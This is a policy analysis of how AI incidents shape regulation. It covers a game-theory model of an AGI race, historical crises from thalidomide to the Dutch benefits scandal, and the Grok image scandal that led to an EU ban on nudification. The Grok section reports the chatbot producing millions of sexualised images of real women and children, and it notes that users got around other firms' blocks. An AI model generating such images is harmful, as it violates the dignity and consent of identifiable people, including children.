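An AI accident could also change how developers behave without any new law. Many people hope for a warning shot, an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to leave time to act. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such an incident would probably not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can.

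In Tan's model, two rivals are close to deploying such a system. Whoever deploys first has already spent an amount I and wins a prize worth V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. In the simplest version the loser gets nothing, so the expected payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

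The disaster term is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first leaves πV − I. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect which option the developer chooses. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose the prize is worth 500, the investment is 90 and the system is 90% likely to be safe. After a warning shot, both sides believe they would each lose 10,000 in a disaster instead of 1,000. These numbers are invented too, and Tan's comparison does not include the last row.

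| Expected payoff | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 260 | −640 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 360 | 360 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

After the warning shot, deploying has an expected loss of 640. The developer still deploys because it expects to lose 1,000 if its rival deploys first. Tan calls the conditions in which developers race despite an expected loss the "suicide region". The region is larger the more harmful the disaster would be. In this example, a developer would race for any prize worth more than 100, but racing has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 211 before the warning shot, or 1,211 after it.

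Under nuclear deterrence, if both sides can retaliate, a government that holds back can expect peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In Tan's race, however, holding back offers no protection because the rival's system may cause the same disaster.

### What would change the result

The result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. The table's last row drops that assumption. Once the loss from a disaster is 10,000, both sides do better if neither deploys, and neither gains by deploying alone, since its payoff would fall from 0 to −640. When the loss had been only 1,000, deploying alone would have raised the payoff from 0 to 260. A warning shot could therefore make a mutual halt stable, provided each side trusts the other to keep to it.

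Tan replies that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which reached a similar conclusion, describes the time before a race begins, when the players can still choose to cooperate. Whether that time has passed is a political question that the equations can't settle. Mutual monitoring of computing and safety tests would help, but Tan expects it to calm only the early stages of a race, because a developer that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system.

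A warning shot could also change how likely developers think a disaster is, and that probability doesn't cancel out completely. If both lowered their estimate of safety from 90% to 50%, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 360 to 160, and it would disappear only if their estimate fell below 18%. The incident could even speed up the race if each developer trusts its own system more than its rival's. If each rated its own system 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%, the advantage would rise from 460 to 1,360 after the warning shot, because each would believe it was protecting the world from the other.

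Enforceable rules have a more reliable effect. A penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys an unsafe system doesn't cancel out. In the example, a penalty of 3,600 would remove the advantage if it were due only after a disaster, which has a 10% chance of happening. Tan calculates that the penalty must equal the combined loss of both sides (twice D) to make developers as careful as society would want, whatever the prize. Nobody could pay that much after a global catastrophe or post it as collateral beforehand.

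Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. However, the equations still treat the loss as happening only when the system proves unsafe. If the loss is certain, as in the proposal, a deposit of 360 would be enough in the example instead of 3,600. Guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would also remove the advantage of deploying first.

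The EU is mostly not a competitor in this race, but a disaster would harm it too, and it could impose some of the penalties. The AI Act's fines look small next to a prize that Tan equates with dominance over every rival, although losing access to the European market would cost a developer more. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing. The model therefore doesn't contradict Kingdon or Birkland, who wrote about lawmakers. It suggests that, after an accident, a binding law would do more than developers voicing alarm.

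### Whether incidents change minds

Few experiments have directly tested how AI incidents affect support for regulation. A good experiment would show some people a report of an AI accident and others an unrelated article, then compare their opinions immediately and again some weeks later.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans different messages about AI and the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Information can therefore change opinions about AI rules, but good news about energy use is very different from a hospital failure, and none of the closest studies tested how people react to such a failure.

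In a seven-country survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. An incident that made AI seem more dangerous might therefore increase support for regulation on both the left and the right. But people who already favour regulation may also be more likely to see AI as dangerous, and the survey can't show which view comes first. Its experiment compared designs for AI rules and did not test reactions to accidents.

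Officials can only guess which incidents would have the most effect. IAPP's *AI risks are here* describes a panel with Irish and British officials that considered cyberattacks that use AI, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure. Harm to children probably comes closest to Birkland's definition, because parents need no technical knowledge to understand it. A cyberattack may be more dangerous but harder to explain.

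### What to check in a crisis

The theories and tests suggest eight questions to ask about any crisis that supposedly changed AI policy. A crisis that met most of the conditions and changed nothing would count against the theories, as would a major reform after a crisis that met few of them.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Visible harm | Were there identifiable victims, and did the public learn of the harm as soon as officials did? |
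| Clear cause | Did investigators link the harm to a gap in the rules or their enforcement? |
| Ready proposal | Had someone written down a remedy before the event, and did it fit the cause? |
| Powerful sponsor | Did a minister, commissioner or leading member of Parliament take it up? |
| Enough agreement | Could the institutions agree, or had the subject already divided them? |
| Legal opening | Was a suitable bill already under negotiation, or did an authority already have the power to act? |
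| Enforceable result | Did companies face new duties or penalties, or only more attention? |
| Effect of the crisis itself | Was the change already under way, and did similar places change without a crisis? |

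## Four past crises and what changed after them

The drug thalidomide, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal each led to new rules in Europe. Some of the rules came much faster than others, and only some dealt with what had gone wrong. In three of the cases, several governments reacted differently to the same shock, so comparing them reveals more than studying a single country would.

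### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative supposedly safe even for pregnant women. It caused severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened arms and legs. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn (2021), in *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, put the number of affected children at some 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company of his suspicions on 15 November 1961, and it withdrew the drug from the German market later that month.

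The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better safety data. The American manufacturer still gave doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for supposed clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients took them, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The FDA's own history, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, links 17 American births to the drug.

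A proposal for reform already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising, but his bill was losing momentum. To revive the bill, he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed a revised version unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later, less than three months after the story broke.

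Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. The 1962 law required the agency's explicit approval, proof that the drug worked, reports of serious side effects and the informed consent of people in trials. FDA officials had drafted some of these provisions to prevent another thalidomide disaster. But the requirement to prove effectiveness came from the earlier campaign, and it wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Kefauver lost most of the measures against high prices, according to *Orphans in the Market*.

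Critics still argue about how much harm the law did. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the following decade. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic", mainly because it entrenched animal testing. In *Thalidomide and its sequelae* (2012), Emanuel, Rawlins and colleagues, several of them senior British regulators, reply that the 1960s were a golden age for drug research. Some of the missing drugs may not have worked, so the fall in approvals is a poor measure of what patients lost.

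European governments were slower. The European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's predecessor, adopted its first medicines directive in January 1965. It banned the sale of branded medicines without official authorisation and required authorities to refuse harmful or ineffective products. The European Commission now says that much of the impetus came from thalidomide. But the directive, reprinted in the Commission's *The Rules Governing Medicaments in the European Community* (1978), also states that differing national rules hindered trade, so the six member states might eventually have agreed on common rules without a disaster.

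The directive gave member states 18 months to change their laws and five years to apply the rules to medicines already on sale. West Germany, where the disaster began, did not have a full licensing system until January 1978, more than 11 years after the first deadline.

West Germany had passed its first national medicines law in May 1961, six months before the withdrawal of thalidomide. According to Voit's *Rechtsgutachten Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*, a legal opinion for the German health ministry, companies only had to register their products, and the authorities did not check whether they were safe. Harmful effects, even once discovered, were not grounds for removing a product from the register. An amendment in 1964 tightened the requirements, but the federal health office still could not carry out its own investigations. A stricter draft of 1971 failed when parliament was dissolved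 early. In September 1975, seven members of the Bundestag, the lower house, travelled to the United States to see how the FDA and other bodies worked, and a new law followed in 1976.

Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn describe an industry-friendly government and a public that saw drug companies as part of the country's post-war recovery. The state also left much of the supervision to the medical profession. A criminal trial of Grünenthal employees ended in 1970 with a settlement, and the court stated that serious doubt about a drug's safety should be enough to take it off the market. Little changed in practice. Duogynon, a hormonal pregnancy test that some doctors suspected of causing birth defects, stayed on sale in West Germany until 1981, although Sweden and Norway had banned such tests by 1973. Whether Duogynon caused defects is still disputed.

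Britain shows how a voluntary scheme can make a law seem less urgent. A government working party had been studying the safety of medicines since 1959. In June 1963 ministers set up a committee to assess new drugs, but it had no power to keep them off the market. Drug companies cooperated anyway, partly to avoid the FDA's stricter procedures, according to Emanuel and colleagues. Parliament passed the Medicines Act only in October 1968, and it took effect on 1 September 1971, according to *Annex H* of the IMMDS Review, an official inquiry into harmful treatments.

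The United States acted much faster than Europe, which Emanuel and colleagues find paradoxical. The difference is less surprising given that the United States already had a drug regulator, a bill and a senator who had spent three years promoting it, while most European governments first had to build a system for approving medicines. Kelsey's refusal was also an argument for such a system, because she had used powers that her European counterparts lacked to keep the drug off the American market.

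### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Three days later the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, suspended a recent extension of German reactors' lifetimes. She also announced safety checks on all 17 reactors. The seven oldest went offline for three months, and an eighth was already out of service.

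On 6 June the government adopted a bill to abandon nuclear power, and the Bundestag passed it on 30 June by 513 votes to 79, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*. The states approved it on 8 July, and it took effect on 6 August, less than five months after the accident. The eight reactors never reopened.

This was quick partly because the policy was old. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's coalition had weakened it only in autumn 2010. The Deccan Herald noted in 2011 that the new plan closely resembled the earlier one. Officials knew how such a law would work, and the Social Democrats and Greens, now in opposition, could hardly vote against their own policy.

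*Japan Atomic Woes Trigger Policy Review in Germany* (Global Issues, 2011) reported that Merkel was under pressure from the opposition and a large anti-nuclear movement. Her party also faced an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 58 years. It lost, and the Greens led a German state government for the first time. The main resistance came from the power companies. E.ON and RWE did not rule out going to court, according to Industrial Info Resources.

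Several companies did sue. Courts later found that the state of Hesse had closed RWE's Biblis plant unlawfully in March 2011, without giving the company a proper hearing. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. A court could similarly rule against an AI regulator that blocked a model within three days of an accident without holding a hearing.

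The technical evidence did not make the decision necessary. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants seemed better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure. It found no consistent pattern linked to a plant's age, although the government had shut the oldest ones. A separate ethics commission accepted that the risks may not have changed, but said that people now saw them differently, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. This change in perception may have been reasonable, because an accident in a technically advanced country is some evidence that experts elsewhere have also been too confident.

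France and Britain kept using nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, so closing reactors quickly would have been far more expensive than in Germany, where the share was less than a quarter. French authorities ordered safety upgrades instead. A 2015 law set a target of cutting the nuclear share to 50%, but France later dropped the target. Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no reason to curtail operations at British plants, and in 2016 the government approved a new one at Hinkley Point.

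Differences in national caution don't explain this well. France scores higher than Germany on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index and Britain scores lower, yet both kept their reactors. Germany had a strong Green party, an existing exit plan and a close regional election two weeks after the accident.

The EU's response fell in between. Within two weeks, its leaders called for safety tests of every nuclear plant in the Union, and governments then drew up national plans to fix the weaknesses the tests found. The EU adopted a stricter directive on nuclear safety in July 2014. In Germany, nine reactors continued to run after 2011. The government kept the last three open until April 2023, several months longer than planned, because it feared an energy shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine.

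### Snowden and the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation in January 2012, almost 17 months before Snowden's leaks. Early negotiations went badly for its supporters. By May 2013, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee had received more than 3,000 amendments and postponed its vote (Rossi, 2018, *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*).

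Google, Facebook and Microsoft employed former politicians and officials to lobby on the bill. American diplomats warned that it would slow trade. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member who led Parliament's work on it, told *Le Monde* that more than 80% of the amendments suggested by outsiders came from companies, mostly in Silicon Valley. On 6 June 2013, the justice commissioner Viviane Reding was still trying to ensure that the new law would be no weaker than the 1995 law it would replace.

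The Guardian and The Washington Post then published documents from Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The documents described a programme called PRISM, through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies. Rossi counted articles on internet privacy in leading newspapers from the five largest EU countries and found that coverage tripled. Companies that had lobbied alongside the American government now had to distance themselves from it.

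Parliament's position hardened. The Commission's first draft had restricted the transfer of Europeans' data to foreign governments, but officials removed the clause after American pressure. The committee put it back once the leaks became public, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU Data Protection Rules Might Transform the Internet*. The committee approved the bill almost unanimously on 21 October 2013, and the full Parliament followed in March 2014 with 621 votes in favour. The final law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, twice what the Commission had proposed.

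Rossi convincingly explains the change of mood in Parliament, but the newspaper count is less direct evidence than it looks. Stories about Snowden himself count as stories about internet privacy, so the increase doesn't show how many readers had heard of the bill. Mondaq reported that the leaks also delayed the committee's vote at first, because members wanted to discuss PRISM.

The effect on national governments was much weaker. Rossi's sources named Germany, Sweden and Britain as the main opponents of the bill in the Council before the leaks. Ermert (2013) reported in *Data protection marathon in Europe* that, shortly before the committee voted, the conservative negotiator Axel Voss doubted that the member states would deliver. Retzer and Łopatowska reported that EU leaders declined, four days after the vote, to commit to adopting the law by early 2014. Governments agreed on a position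 only in June 2015. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018, almost five years after the leaks. The scandal probably did more to make the law strict than to speed it up.

The GDPR also did little about the surveillance that Snowden had revealed. It regulates companies and ordinary public bodies, while national security remains a matter for each member state. John Higgins, the head of the industry association DigitalEurope, complained in 2013 that Reding was confusing the two subjects and that government surveillance was the bigger threat to privacy. He had an interest in saying so, but he was right that the bill wouldn't restrict intelligence agencies. France and Britain gave theirs broader legal powers in 2015 and 2016.

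The United States passed no equivalent of the GDPR. President Obama had proposed a "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights" in February 2012, but Congress had no bill close to adoption that the leaks could have helped to pass. PRISM targeted foreigners abroad, so Americans worried more about the NSA's bulk collection of their own phone records, which Congress ended in June 2015.

In December 2013 several technology companies sided with the critics and launched a campaign to reform government surveillance, which drew attention away from their own use of data. Supporters of the GDPR could present American companies as accomplices of a foreign intelligence service, an argument that made no sense in Washington.

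### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For about 15 years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). One student with three small children received a bill for more than €100,000, according to an article preserved in the AI Incident Database. She fought the authorities for nine years, and during that time she suffered from depression and separated from her children's father.

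From 2013 a self-learning system gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show why a score was high, so they could not easily notice when it had picked someone for a bad reason. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concluded that the unregulated use of algorithms had led to discrimination. A human was in the loop throughout but lacked the information that Article 14 of the AI Act would now require.

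The algorithm was only part of the problem. BTW Media points out that a high score led to a check, and that officials, rather than the software, decided what happened next. Under the prevailing reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until October 2019, a parent who couldn't document a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit. An earlier scandal also contributed to the crisis. Parliament had itself demanded a crackdown in 2013, after television reports about Bulgarian gangs defrauding the benefits system.

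When the harm became public, no one had a remedy ready. A few members of parliament, journalists and a lawyer for some of the families pursued the case, while the tax authority withheld documents. A parliamentary committee published a highly critical report in December 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. The resignation did little political damage, because an election was due in March anyway, Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister.

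The new safeguards took another two years. In December 2022 the government launched a public register of the algorithms that authorities use, and in January 2023 the data protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms (DutchNews, *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog*, 2023). By February 2024 the state had taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts and arrears, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024).

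The Dutch Algorithm Register is useful but limited. In its entry *Calculate childcare allowance*, parents can read what data the calculation uses, that it has run since November 2011 and that the authority has assessed its effect on data protection. But nobody has to approve an entry before the algorithm goes into use, and an inaccurate or incomplete entry could reassure people without good reason.

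Demand for data also persisted. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*, the government promised to make both the register and human rights assessments compulsory. At the same time, parliament was considering a bill to let agencies and private companies pool data and search it for signs of serious crime. Campaigners called the bill "Super-SyRI", after a fraud-detection system that a Dutch court had stopped in 2020.

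The EU's AI Act treats software that helps decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, but its main duties for such software have been postponed until December 2027, almost seven years after the Dutch government fell.

### A court ruling without a crisis

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 changed the rules on a similar problem, people relying too heavily on a score, even though there had been no national scandal. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete some of the data and, dissatisfied with the answer, took the case to a court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021, that court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

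The court ruled 26 months later that a decisive score is itself an automated decision. The ruling did not need a minister to sponsor it or a parliamentary majority to approve it. It took slightly longer than the Dutch register and supervisory unit, but it binds all 27 EU countries and applied without a transition period.

This route has its own limits. Judges can only interpret existing law, and someone has to bring a suitable case. Judges can also rule wrongly for years, as many Dutch families found when they appealed against their bills. Courts don't check anyone's software after a judgment, so its effect depends on whether data protection authorities and other courts apply it. The German government proposed detailed rules on credit scoring in 2024, but the coalition collapsed before parliament could pass them.

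### Comparing the response lags

The table counts calendar months from the thalidomide withdrawal in November 1961, the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the first Snowden reports in June 2013 and the Dutch parliamentary report of December 2020. For SCHUFA, it counts from the German court's question.

| Case | Official step | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | United States: law signed | 11 |
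| | Britain: voluntary committee set up | 19 |
| | West Germany: stricter registration | 31 |
| | EEC: directive adopted | 38 |
| | Britain: Medicines Act in force | 118 |
| | West Germany: licensing in force | 194 |
| Fukushima | Germany: oldest reactors suspended | under 1 |
| | Germany: exit law in force | 5 |
| | EU: stricter safety directive | 40 |
| | Germany: last reactors closed | 145 |
| Snowden | European Parliament: position adopted | 9 |
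| | EU: GDPR adopted | 34 |
| | EU: GDPR applies | 59 |
| Dutch benefits scandal | Government resigns | 1 |
| | Algorithm register launched | 24 |
| | Supervisory unit starts | 25 |
| | EU: AI Act duties for benefits systems due | 84 |
| SCHUFA (no crisis) | EU: ruling on credit scores | 26 |

The crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, followed a similar timetable. In March 1996 Britain announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. The EU adopted the law creating the European Food Safety Authority 70 months later, in January 2002.

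The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. The register came about 18 years after the first Dutch families were wrongly treated in 2004. The American law came three months after Kefauver alerted the American press to thalidomide in July 1962. When a harm builds up slowly, as the Dutch one did, most of the delay may pass before anyone in power admits that there is a crisis.

In each case where lawmakers acted within a year, they had a text to start from: Kefauver's bill, the German exit law of 2002 or the Commission's draft of the GDPR. But having a proposal was not enough. British experts were already working on the safety of medicines while thalidomide was still on sale, but Britain took almost ten years to put a binding law into force.

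These comparisons count against the idea that a fixed national attitude to risk determines how fast a government responds. West Germany took 16 years to introduce full licensing of medicines, but Germany decided within five months to give up nuclear power. Attitudes may have changed in the decades between those decisions, but change over time can't explain why Germany, France and Britain reacted differently to the same accident in 2011. The United States, which has a reputation for taking risks, was the first to tighten its drug laws after thalidomide. This fits Vogel's argument that American regulation was generally stricter than European regulation in the 1960s.

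These four cases can disprove sweeping claims. Germany's reactor closures show that a European government can act within days, and France and Britain show that even a very large shock may not change a country's policy. But the cases can't show how often crises lead to reform, because famous crises tend to be the ones that did.

It is also unclear how much of the change each crisis caused. The EU would probably have passed some version of the GDPR without Snowden, and the EEC had commercial reasons to harmonise its medicine laws. A different German government might have restored the nuclear exit after the next election. The Dutch register is the hardest change to imagine without its scandal, and it is also the weakest of the new rules.

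## The Grok image scandal and the ban that followed

On 29 December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Many used it to make images in which women and children appeared undressed. By December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that make such images was in effect. No other AI scandal has changed European law so directly, although lawmakers put the ban in the same bill that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

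### How many images

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives the most cautious count. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and the newspaper estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reached a higher figure with an AI-assisted check of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days gives about 3 million. But CCDH's count included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains. CCDH also didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests, so it couldn't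 tell who had consented.

CCDH estimated that 23,338 of the images showed children. Each picture in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the estimate is based on roughly 100 pictures and could be off by a fifth in either direction through chance alone. The lower end of that range is still almost 19,000 images in 11 days. However, not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

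### The first reactions and the case against X

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical blocks on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). French investigators searched X's Paris office on 3 February as part of a wider inquiry.

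The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

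The Commission had still not decided the case by 3 December, more than ten months after opening it. This is not unusually slow for the DSA. An earlier investigation of X, over matters such as misleading verification badges, took about two years to produce a €120 million fine in late 2025. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in that case only in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

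Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another AI rule or should have enforced the ones it had. For X, the case for enforcement is persuasive, because the company already had a duty to assess the risk and the Commission could already fine it. But the strictest DSA duties apply only to very large platforms, not to the small websites that sell "nudification", the removal of clothes from a photo.

### How the ban got into the bill

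The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI 40 days before X introduced the feature, and the proposal did not include such a ban. Spain's government says it proposed one in January (La Moncloa, 2026, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes*). By 4 February, France, Ireland and Slovenia also supported a ban (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*). It wasn't certain that lawmakers could legally add one to this bill.

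The first French and Spanish drafts appeared in a Council paper of 11 February. They covered AI systems "intended to" make sexual images without consent, according to Stieffatre in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*. That wording would cover a nudification app, but xAI could have argued that it intended Grok for other things. Later that month, Spain proposed covering systems with the "objective, or the effect" of creating a false intimate scene, which would be much harder for xAI to avoid.

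The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 governments from late February. Spain called its proposal a "red line" and said Grok had made it necessary. Ireland supported adding the ban to the Omnibus but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia agreed and warned against duplicating existing laws. Belgium supported the aim as long as it didn't delay the bill.

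Finland objected to the timing. It argued that new prohibitions could complicate the negotiations and push adoption "ever closer to the start of August 2026", when the high-risk duties would begin unless the Omnibus postponed them. Companies and public bodies needed to know well before then which rules would apply to them.

On 6 March, the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026) listed the Cypriot presidency's latest changes and still mentioned no new ban. The presidency then added one to the final compromise, with German and Slovak support, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. The Council adopted that position on 13 March. Members of the European Parliament backed a similar ban the same week, The Record reported.

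Finland's fear was reasonable but mostly didn't come true. The talks overran because of a different dispute, and the law entered into force six days before the August deadline.

### What the EU banned

The ban covers selling, putting into service or using two kinds of AI system in the EU. The first kind makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second makes child sexual abuse material, though here the ban has narrow exceptions, for example for the police.

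Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a general image generator stays legal if it has adequate safeguards against this use. For example, a generator should be lawful if it reliably refuses when someone uploads a colleague's holiday photo and asks for a nude version. Asking the user to tick a box confirming consent probably isn't enough, because the colleague never sees the box. Anyone who removes the safeguards from an openly available model is responsible for the altered system.

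### How much of this was due to Grok

The written record suggests that the Grok scandal largely explains the timing of the ban. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had no such ban, the known proposals to add one all date from 2026, and Spain gave Grok as its reason. France argued more generally that the DSA covered the spread of child abuse images on large platforms, not their creation, and that criminal law mostly acted after the harm was done.

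The problem was much older than the Grok scandal. In September 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than 20 girls, which caused an outcry. The EU was then negotiating the original AI Act, and Spain was chairing the Council. The deal reached that December required labels on deepfakes but didn't ban nudification, so visible victims and a bill still under negotiation were not enough to bring about a ban in 2023.

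The Grok scandal was far larger and involved a famous company that had made the tool available to millions of people. The ban also had sponsors in both institutions. Spain's government claims credit for it, and so does Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped lead Parliament's work on the bill, in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Without the scandal, the EU might have banned these tools eventually, but probably not in this bill.

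### Eleven months from scandal to ban

| Step | Date | Days since the feature appeared |
|---|---|---|
| X limits the feature to paying users | 9 January 2026 | 11 |
| Commission opens its investigation | 26 January 2026 | 28 |
| French and Spanish drafts in a Council paper | 11 February 2026 | 44 |
| Council position includes a ban | 13 March 2026 | 74 |
| Council and Parliament reach a deal | 7 May 2026 | 129 |
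| Council gives final approval | 29 June 2026 | 182 |
| Law enters into force | 27 July 2026 | 210 |
| Ban applies | 2 December 2026 | 338 |
| Commission decides the case against X | No decision by 3 December 2026 | – |

Spain made its proposal about one month after the scandal began, lawmakers adopted the ban after about six months, and it began to apply after about 11. Almost half of the 11 months came after adoption, mainly because lawmakers gave companies until December to adapt their systems. X had needed about two weeks to add its first blocks. Counted from the Almendralejo case, the ban took 39 months to apply.

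Britain and the United States relied more on laws they already had. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, two weeks before the Commission did. In February, ministers brought into force a 2025 provision that made it an offence to create intimate images without consent. The American Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a crime, dates from May 2025, before the Grok scandal.

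*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that both countries now require platforms to remove the images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. The EU's ban is meant to stop anyone from making such images, but a removal deadline helps people whose pictures are already online.

### The first days of enforcement

On 2 December, nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One site under Estonian law appeared to have closed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

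Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This suggests their safeguards are weak, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the law protects identifiable people. Inspectors would face the same problem, because a proper test needs a photo of a real person. The article suggests a legal procedure for testing with photos that volunteers donate.

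On the ban's first day, the Commission acted mainly against the companies that help people find nudification apps. It used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these apps off their services, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet have final official guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

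National authorities supervise most of the websites, while Grok should fall to the AI Office because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work, Köver writes, but Austria had still not named an authority, according to a press release from the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026). A few days is too short to judge the ban. Operators of small, often offshore sites have little reason to close them before an authority acts.

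### Why it was quick, and why other AI rules may not be

The scandal met most of the conditions in theories of crisis and reform. Anyone could understand the harm, and the victims were identifiable. Some lawmakers also had personal reasons to care. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, had been a target of deepfakes. In an audit published after the vote, Shultz and colleagues linked 46 women in Parliament to deepfake pornography, though they found manipulated images of only eight still online.

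The ban also cost European industry little. No major European company depended on selling nonconsensual nude images, and OpenAI and Google already blocked requests for them, though users could get around the blocks. Developers of open models had more to lose, but under the law, whoever removes a model's safeguards is responsible. Lawmakers could write the core of the ban in one sentence and attach the ban to a bill that governments urgently wanted to pass.

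Rules on human oversight have few of these advantages. A biased ranking tool harms job applicants out of public view, and the many companies that use such software would have to pay for training and supervision. Lawmakers postponed these rules in the same bill that banned sexual deepfakes, so an AI scandal can speed up one rule without speeding up another.

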